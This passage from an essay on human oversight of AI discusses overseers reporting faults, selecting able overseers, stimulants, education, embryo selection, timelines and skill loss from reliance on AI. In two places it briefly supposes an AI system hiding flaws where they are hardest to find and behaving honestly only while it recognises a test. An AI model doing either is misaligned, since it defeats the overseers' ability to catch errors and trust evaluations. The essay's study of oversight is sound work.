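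Noticing a fault is useless if the overseer doesn't report it. Analysts at Renaissance Technologies, for example, saw through Madoff's trades but did not alert the regulator. An overseer who notices 48% of faults but reports only 70% of those will flag 34%, while a less able colleague who notices 40% and reports 95% of those will flag 38%.

A laboratory could test this willingness. After a candidate finds a planted fault, a senior colleague or the AI system could insist that the work is fine and that the deadline is near. Some trials should involve sound work and a good rebuttal, to distinguish people who hold their ground when they are right from people who never back down. Working rules can also help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a written reason for agreeing with a machine as well as for disagreeing, and checking a sample of agreements for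 rubber-stamping. Overseers who must explain their approvals can no longer avoid effort by approving everything.

### Rare flaws that few people can see

The average hit rates above understate the case for selecting able overseers, because they treat every flaw as one that any overseer might notice. Some flaws may be so intricate that most people would never see them, no matter how many people looked or for how long. The gaps in Wiles's and Mochizuki's proofs were like this, and a capable system hiding a flaw would have reason to put it somewhere just as hard to spot.

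Suppose only people at least two standard deviations above the average candidate in detection skill, about one in 44, can see a particular flaw. A team of ten ordinary overseers has a 21% chance of including at least one of them. If the laboratory instead chooses all ten from the top tenth on a test that correlates 0.3 with detection skill, each has a 6% chance of being able to see the flaw, and the team's chance rises to 48%. Selecting with the same test led overseers to catch only four more ordinary flaws out of 50, but here it more than doubles the chance that anyone can catch the flaw. If missing the flaw could lead to a catastrophe, this increase matters far more than the modest rise in the average hit rate.

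The argument depends on how many dangerous flaws are of this kind, which nobody knows. It also supports selecting overseers by whatever best predicts the rare skill. For a flaw in number theory, that would be a track record in number theory. No such record exists for an unfamiliar kind of flaw, so general ability may be the best guide.

Such a team also needs an alternative to averaging ratings or taking a majority vote. Those methods work well when every overseer has some chance of noticing a flaw, but if only one of ten can see it, the other nine will outvote that person. A single objection would have to be enough to pause the work until others had examined the reasons for it. This is practical if a flaw is much easier to confirm than to find, and if the overseer who found it can explain it to those who missed it.

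## Trials of enhancing overseers

Selection can only find ability that candidates already have. Some people who fear that advanced AI will escape human control want to go further and make people much more intelligent than anyone alive today.

### The proposal and the replies

The best-known advocate of making humans smarter is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Nate Soares. The book's website sets out the case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, which is mainly about alignment, the problem of building an AI whose aims are compatible with human survival. Some researchers hope AI systems will solve this problem for them, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could check whether an AI's plan was safe.

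They compare today's researchers with alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to turn lead into gold. They say that believing you have solved alignment is currently little evidence that you have. People slightly smarter than Einstein might notice their own rationalizing and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. This is partly a claim about oversight, because it takes good discrimination to tell a sound plan from a merely impressive one.

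In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works in the field, proposes creating many people whose intelligence is seven standard deviations above average, equivalent to an IQ of 205. Only about one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably nobody ever has. Benson-Tilsen thinks handling advanced AI requires solving philosophical problems that today's population couldn't solve in a few decades.

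In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), published under the name tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen also applies a "reversal test". Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would make AI safer. It would be a surprising coincidence if the current level were exactly the best, so raising it would probably help. This is a reasonable argument about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

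Benson-Tilsen collects objections to enhancing human intelligence in *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026). The most worrying is that enhanced people might speed up the development of dangerous AI more than its regulation. AI research depends heavily on difficult new ideas, while regulation depends more on explaining the danger, negotiating and overcoming lobbying, which extra intelligence may not speed up as much. AI research also attracts bright people and pays them well.

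Part 1 of the argument includes the reply that smarter developers would be more likely to see the danger and stop, and the concession that very intelligent people can also talk themselves into false beliefs. Among Stanovich and West's students, those with higher cognitive ability were almost as biased towards their own side as the others. These students were within the normal range of ability, so people far beyond it might still be better at noticing their own rationalizations, but there is no direct evidence that they would be.

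Advocates also disagree about who would get the enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a team of visibly altruistic people in a carefully designed institution, and acknowledge the fear that such a team might seize power. Benson-Tilsen thinks that restricting enhancement to chosen people would be mostly unworkable and ethically fraught. If everyone had access, most enhanced people would choose their own careers, and few might become overseers.

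### Stimulants

Drugs are the quickest way to try to enhance an overseer. Benson-Tilsen dismisses them as too weak to produce geniuses, but even a modest improvement could help with oversight.

Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested three prescription stimulants on people solving the knapsack problem. The task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. For example, if the limit is 10 kg, the choice might be between one item that weighs 6 kg and is worth $66 and two that each weigh 5 kg and are worth $50. The 6 kg item has the highest value per kilogram, but it leaves no room for the others, so the best choice is the two 5 kg items, worth $100 together. With 12 items there are 4,096 combinations, so people need a systematic way of searching. Finding a defect spread across several files also takes systematic searching, although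 the tasks are otherwise very different.

Forty adults aged 18 to 35 took methylphenidate (often sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per session, in four sessions at least a week apart. In each session they tried eight problems twice. They solved about half, and the drugs did not significantly change that share, but the total value of the items they chose was slightly lower on the drugs.

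The drugs increased effort but reduced its quality. According to Good Morning America's *'Smart' drugs may backfire when used as cognitive enhancers, study finds*, people on methylphenidate took about 50% longer. They also moved more items in and out of the bag on methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, but gained less value per move on all three drugs. Their first full selection of items was also more random.

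People who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on each drug, with a correlation of −0.43 for methylphenidate. Luck alone would normally bring good performers back towards the average, but not below it. Stimulants might therefore do the most harm in a laboratory that had carefully selected its overseers. But it is puzzling that people who did relatively well on methylphenidate tended to do relatively badly on dextroamphetamine, since the two drugs act on the brain in similar ways. The trial had only 40 participants, so the pattern needs replication.

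Stimulants also made people take longer in a chess experiment. In *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (Franke, Gransmark and colleagues, 2017), 39 male players took modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo on four different days. Each day they played twenty 15-minute games against a computer set to match their strength. Over all 3,059 games, none of the drugs improved their results. The players thought for longer on all three drugs and lost more games by running out of time.

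When the researchers excluded the 183 games lost on time, players scored higher on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo. The drugs may help people who have enough time to think, but they also caused some of the time losses, so excluding those games removes part of the harm and keeps the benefit. The researchers also found an improvement when they adjusted for game length, but this result has the same problem because the drugs affected length too. Mainz University Medical Center, where the trial took place, says in *The influence of stimulants on performance when playing chess* that other researchers need to replicate the trial.

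Results from simpler mental tests are slightly positive. Roberts, Jones and colleagues combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of healthy people who were not sleep-deprived in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (2020).

| Drug | Overall improvement, in standard deviations | Largest improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | Recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42) |
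| Modafinil | 0.12 | Updating information held in memory (0.28) |
| Dextroamphetamine | No effect found | None |

*The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019), a meta-analysis of 19 trials, found a similar figure for modafinil, 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.15). The improvement in sustained attention is the most relevant to oversight, because reviewers often have to stay alert through hours of mostly sound work. But these trials tested a single dose, and a benefit over one session may not last through months of use. Roberts and colleagues warn that the experiments do not reflect how people use the drugs.

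None of this research measured whether people found errors in someone else's work. A trial could test this by giving the same overseers a drug on one day and a placebo on another, with different planted errors each time. If the drug improved d′ by 0.2 standard deviations and scores on the two days had a correlation of 0.5, a trial with about 200 overseers would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Even a positive result might not justify using the drugs. *Doping im Schachsport* (Wessendorf, 2026) lists a rapid heartbeat, high blood pressure and insomnia among the typical side effects of stimulants, which can also be addictive.

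### Brain training and education

Brain-training programmes aim to improve people's general thinking by having them practise mental tasks, such as remembering letters while doing arithmetic. This requires transfer, meaning that people also improve at tasks they have not practised. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks, such as another memory test. An overseer would need far transfer, which is improvement on very different tasks, such as finding a flaw in an argument.

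*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, by Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, combined the results of earlier meta-analyses. Working memory training improved performance on other memory tasks, but its effect on reasoning, language and other less related skills was small or zero. Adding studies of chess, music and video games did not change this conclusion. *Cognitive Training Does Not Enhance General Cognition*, by Sala and Gobet, also found that several kinds of training had minimal effects on general abilities.

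Some reviews report larger benefits. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Cognitive Interventions for Healthy and Mild Cognitive Impairment Adults* gives an average improvement of 0.23 standard deviations for healthy people. But an average that includes tests similar to the training can be positive even if the training doesn't improve reasoning. The modest benefits of training lie-catchers and peer reviewers suggest that practice at finding planted errors seems a better use of an overseer's time than cognitive training.

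Education has a better record of raising intelligence test scores. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined 42 datasets with more than 600,000 participants. Because people who get more schooling may have been more intelligent to begin with, it included only studies that tried to separate the effect of education from that of prior intelligence.

| Type of study | Estimated gain per extra year, in IQ points |
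|---|---|
| Compares people with different amounts of schooling, after adjusting for an earlier intelligence test | 1.2 |
| Uses a change in the law that made some people stay in school longer | 2.1 |
| Compares children just old enough to start school one year with those who had to wait | 5.2 |

The highest figure comes from children tested soon after their schooling differed, so some of the gain may fade. The lower figures are probably a better guide to lasting effects in adults, but even they may not apply to overseers. Laws that keep people in school longer mainly affect those who would otherwise have left early, and an extra year might do less for the IQ of someone with a doctorate.

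It's also unclear whether schooling improves general ability or only some of the skills that intelligence tests measure. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob's analysis did not cover people's ability to detect errors. If a laboratory sends its overseers back to university, the main benefit may well be domain expertise. A course in statistics could help them find errors in research papers without changing their IQ.

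### Embryo selection

A couple in fertility treatment may have several embryos to choose from. A company can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. The couple could then choose the embryo with the highest predicted intelligence.

The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo depends on how many embryos there are and how good the score is. If the score accounts for a share R² of the variation in IQ, a standard approximation is

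gain in IQ points = i × 15 × √(R² / 2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and i is how many standard deviations the best embryo is expected to be above the embryos' average (1.54 for ten embryos). The formula divides by 2 because siblings share much of their DNA and so differ less than unrelated people.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated a gain of 11.5 IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos and 18.8 from choosing the best of 100. Those estimates assume that embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires a genetic score that explains half the variance in IQ (an R² of 0.5). No score at the time was nearly that good. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used the much weaker scores available by then and estimated a gain of only about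 2.5 points.

Scores have improved since then. Benson-Tilsen cites one that explains more than 12% of the variation in IQ. Putting an R² of 0.12 into the formula gives 5.7 points for ten embryos. The real gain would probably be smaller, because such scores partly reflect family background, which is the same for embryos from the same parents. Many couples also have fewer than ten usable embryos, and some embryos don't lead to a birth.

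These are predictions from genetic data, not results from children born after embryo selection. Individual outcomes would also vary widely. Karavani and colleagues checked their method on large families and found that the child with the highest genetic score for height usually wasn't the tallest. Nobody has measured whether embryo selection produces people who are better at detecting errors.

Some companies already sell parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence. In October 2024 the Guardian reported that Heliospect Genomics had worked with more than a dozen couples, charging them to screen their embryos for predicted IQ. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics and Herasight offered such predictions too. But choosing among one couple's embryos can't produce the people Benson-Tilsen has in mind. A stronger method would repeat the selection over several generations of cells in a laboratory before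 anyone had a baby. Benson-Tilsen calculates that this could add about 50 IQ points even with a score that explains only 12% of the variation.

The necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Benson-Tilsen says the main obstacle is giving laboratory-made cells the chemical markings on DNA that an embryo needs for healthy development. In September 2025, a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making human eggs from skin cells, but the resulting embryos had abnormal chromosomes, and the team expected at least another decade of research before any clinical trial. The 50-point figure also depends on the genetic effects continuing to add up in combinations that no living person has.

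### What gains of this size would do for detection

The worked example for selecting overseers can also be used to estimate what enhancement might achieve. It assumes that an ordinary overseer catches 40% of flaws with 10% false alarms, that general ability has a correlation of 0.3 with d′, and that d′ has a standard deviation of 0.4. If ability causes the whole correlation and its effect never levels off, each extra IQ point adds 0.008 to d′.

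| Enhancement | Gain in IQ points | Hit rate at 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% |
| Methylphenidate, if its average effect applied to general ability | 3 | 41% |
| One more year of education | 1 to 5 | 40% to 42% |
| Best of ten embryos, with a score explaining 12% of IQ | 5.7 | 42% |
| Best of ten embryos, on Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions | 11.5 | 44% |
| Repeated selection in the laboratory | 50 | 56% |
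| Benson-Tilsen's target | 105 | 72% |

Existing methods would therefore help an overseer catch one or two more flaws in every hundred. Adding a second ordinary overseer would help considerably more, even if the two often made the same mistakes. On the same assumptions, even a person with an IQ of 205 would miss more than a quarter of the flaws.

The last two rows are much less reliable than the others, because they extrapolate a relationship from the normal range to people who don't exist. The benefit might level off long before that, or such people might understand AI systems in a way that makes many hidden flaws obvious. The advocates are relying on something like the second possibility, which no existing data can test.

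### Whether there is time

The first drawback Benson-Tilsen lists for changing embryos is the time it takes, because "the baby has to grow up". An embryo selected in December 2026 would be born around September 2027 and be about six months old in March 2028. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by then. Even if OpenAI misses that date by ten years, the child will be only about ten and a half.

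Other forecasts leave more time. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the experts' median estimate for when AI would surpass top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050, assuming that it happens this century. The child would then be about 22. Overseers need years of training after school, so the first selected children would barely have started work. But half the experts gave 2050 or later, and in many of those cases selected people could have full careers as overseers. This milestone is much more demanding than OpenAI's, so the two dates don't contradict each other.

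A simple calculation shows how much depends on how fast AI advances. Suppose that AI too advanced for humans to oversee has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already.

| Chance of arriving each year | Chance that it hasn't arrived after 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 36% | 21% |
| 10% | 12% | 4% |

A delay of thirty years is more realistic for repeated selection in the laboratory, because researchers would first have to develop the method. If the yearly chance is 5%, it would be ready in time in about one case in five. If human survival depends on it, those odds are a reason to fund the research, but not to rely on it when planning oversight for the next decade.

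Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhancement is too slow to prevent a disaster in 2028 or 2032, and say that governments would first have to shut down frontier AI development. Enhanced researchers might then have decades to work on alignment. Benson-Tilsen similarly argues that delaying AI helps only if people have some way to use the time. The case for embryo selection therefore depends largely on whether a long pause is possible, because enhancement would probably come too late otherwise. During the pause there would be no new frontier systems to oversee, and the enhanced people's main job would be research.

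Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but the methods are even less certain. Benson-Tilsen suggests that editing genes in adult brains might raise intelligence by two or three standard deviations at most, because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. Delivering the edits is difficult, and the editing tools can damage DNA. Linking brain areas through implants might need more than a million connections, but current implants provide fewer than 10,000 and kill more neurons than they record.

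In a comment on the LessWrong post *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, someone whose company is developing gene editing to enhance intelligence says that the most likely way to solve alignment is still for smart people to work on it now.

### Losing skill through reliance on AI

While these methods are being developed, overseers may be getting worse. People keep a skill by using it, and AI systems increasingly do the work that overseers once practised on. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the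 system was introduced.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After AI was introduced, the share of their unaided examinations that found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. If an overseer who caught 40% of flaws had the same proportional fall, they would catch about 32%. That is a much larger change than any drug or extra year of education seems likely to produce.

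However, the study doesn't prove that reliance on AI caused the decline. The researchers didn't randomly assign patients or doctors, and they adjusted for only some of the differences between the groups. Total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that something else also changed, such as the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have looked less carefully because they were used to AI pointing things out, and they might be able to reverse that habit quickly.

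The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (July 2026) argues that the problem affects AI oversight generally. As systems improve, they take over more of the work, so their overseers get less of the practice they need to recognize errors. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. This is an opinion piece and doesn't measure anyone's skill before and after using AI. Its argument is plausible, but reviewing is also practice, and a lawyer who got good feedback might become better at reviewing even while becoming worse at drafting.

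General ability may offer little protection against skill loss, because people mostly lose domain expertise. A very intelligent programmer who hasn't read a codebase closely for a year no longer recognizes its patterns and has to work them out again. Intelligence might make relearning faster, but only if something prompts the programmer to start.

The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. It also says that rules should require overseers to demonstrate that they can override a system. For a laboratory, maintaining skill might involve the following:

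- Overseers do a fixed share of their reviews without AI help, including some on difficult work.
- They also write some code or run some experiments themselves, since reviewing alone may not maintain the knowledge they need.
- The unaided reviews include planted errors, and overseers learn afterwards which ones they missed.
- New staff work without AI long enough to acquire the skill in the first place.

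The planted errors would also show whether skill was declining. If an overseer reviewed 100 flawed items this year and another 100 next year, the change in hit rate would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points from chance alone, so a 6-point fall in one person would be weak evidence of a decline. For a team of 20, the standard deviation would be about 1.5 points, and the same average fall would be strong evidence. The main drawback is the extra time. If unaided reviews take twice as long and make up a tenth of the total, the team needs about 10% more hours.

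### Inventing better methods of oversight

Advocates of enhancement can fairly reply to the modest detection figures that enhanced people might devise better oversight methods even if they personally spotted few lies. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence, long before satellites made its effects on clocks obvious. Someone with that kind of ability might think of a way to check an AI system's honesty that nobody else has considered. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also on their book's website, adds that smarter people might design better policies, treaties and professional rules.

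A good method can help far more than a few good reviewers. Suppose a laboratory has 200 overseers who each catch 40% of flaws. Replacing ten of them with people who catch 72% would raise the average to only about 42%. If those ten people instead invented a method that added 0.5 to everyone's d′, the average would rise to 60%. Police trainees improved by a comparable amount when they learned to withhold evidence strategically during interviews, and they didn't need the ability to invent the technique themselves.

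The reply doesn't remove the timing problem, and it also applies to people who are already alive. If IQs follow a normal curve, about 11 million people worldwide score at least 145. Very few of them work on overseeing AI, and a laboratory could recruit some of them this year. Enhancement has a distinct advantage only if the best methods are beyond all of these people, as Benson-Tilsen believes, and nobody can know whether this is true until many more of them have tried.

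Ordinary overseers would also have to decide whether to trust the methods that enhanced researchers invented. They might not understand why a method worked, but they could test it on planted errors and count how many it caught and how many false alarms it raised. Such a test would be less convincing as evidence that the method catches deception, because a system that recognized the test might behave honestly until it was over.
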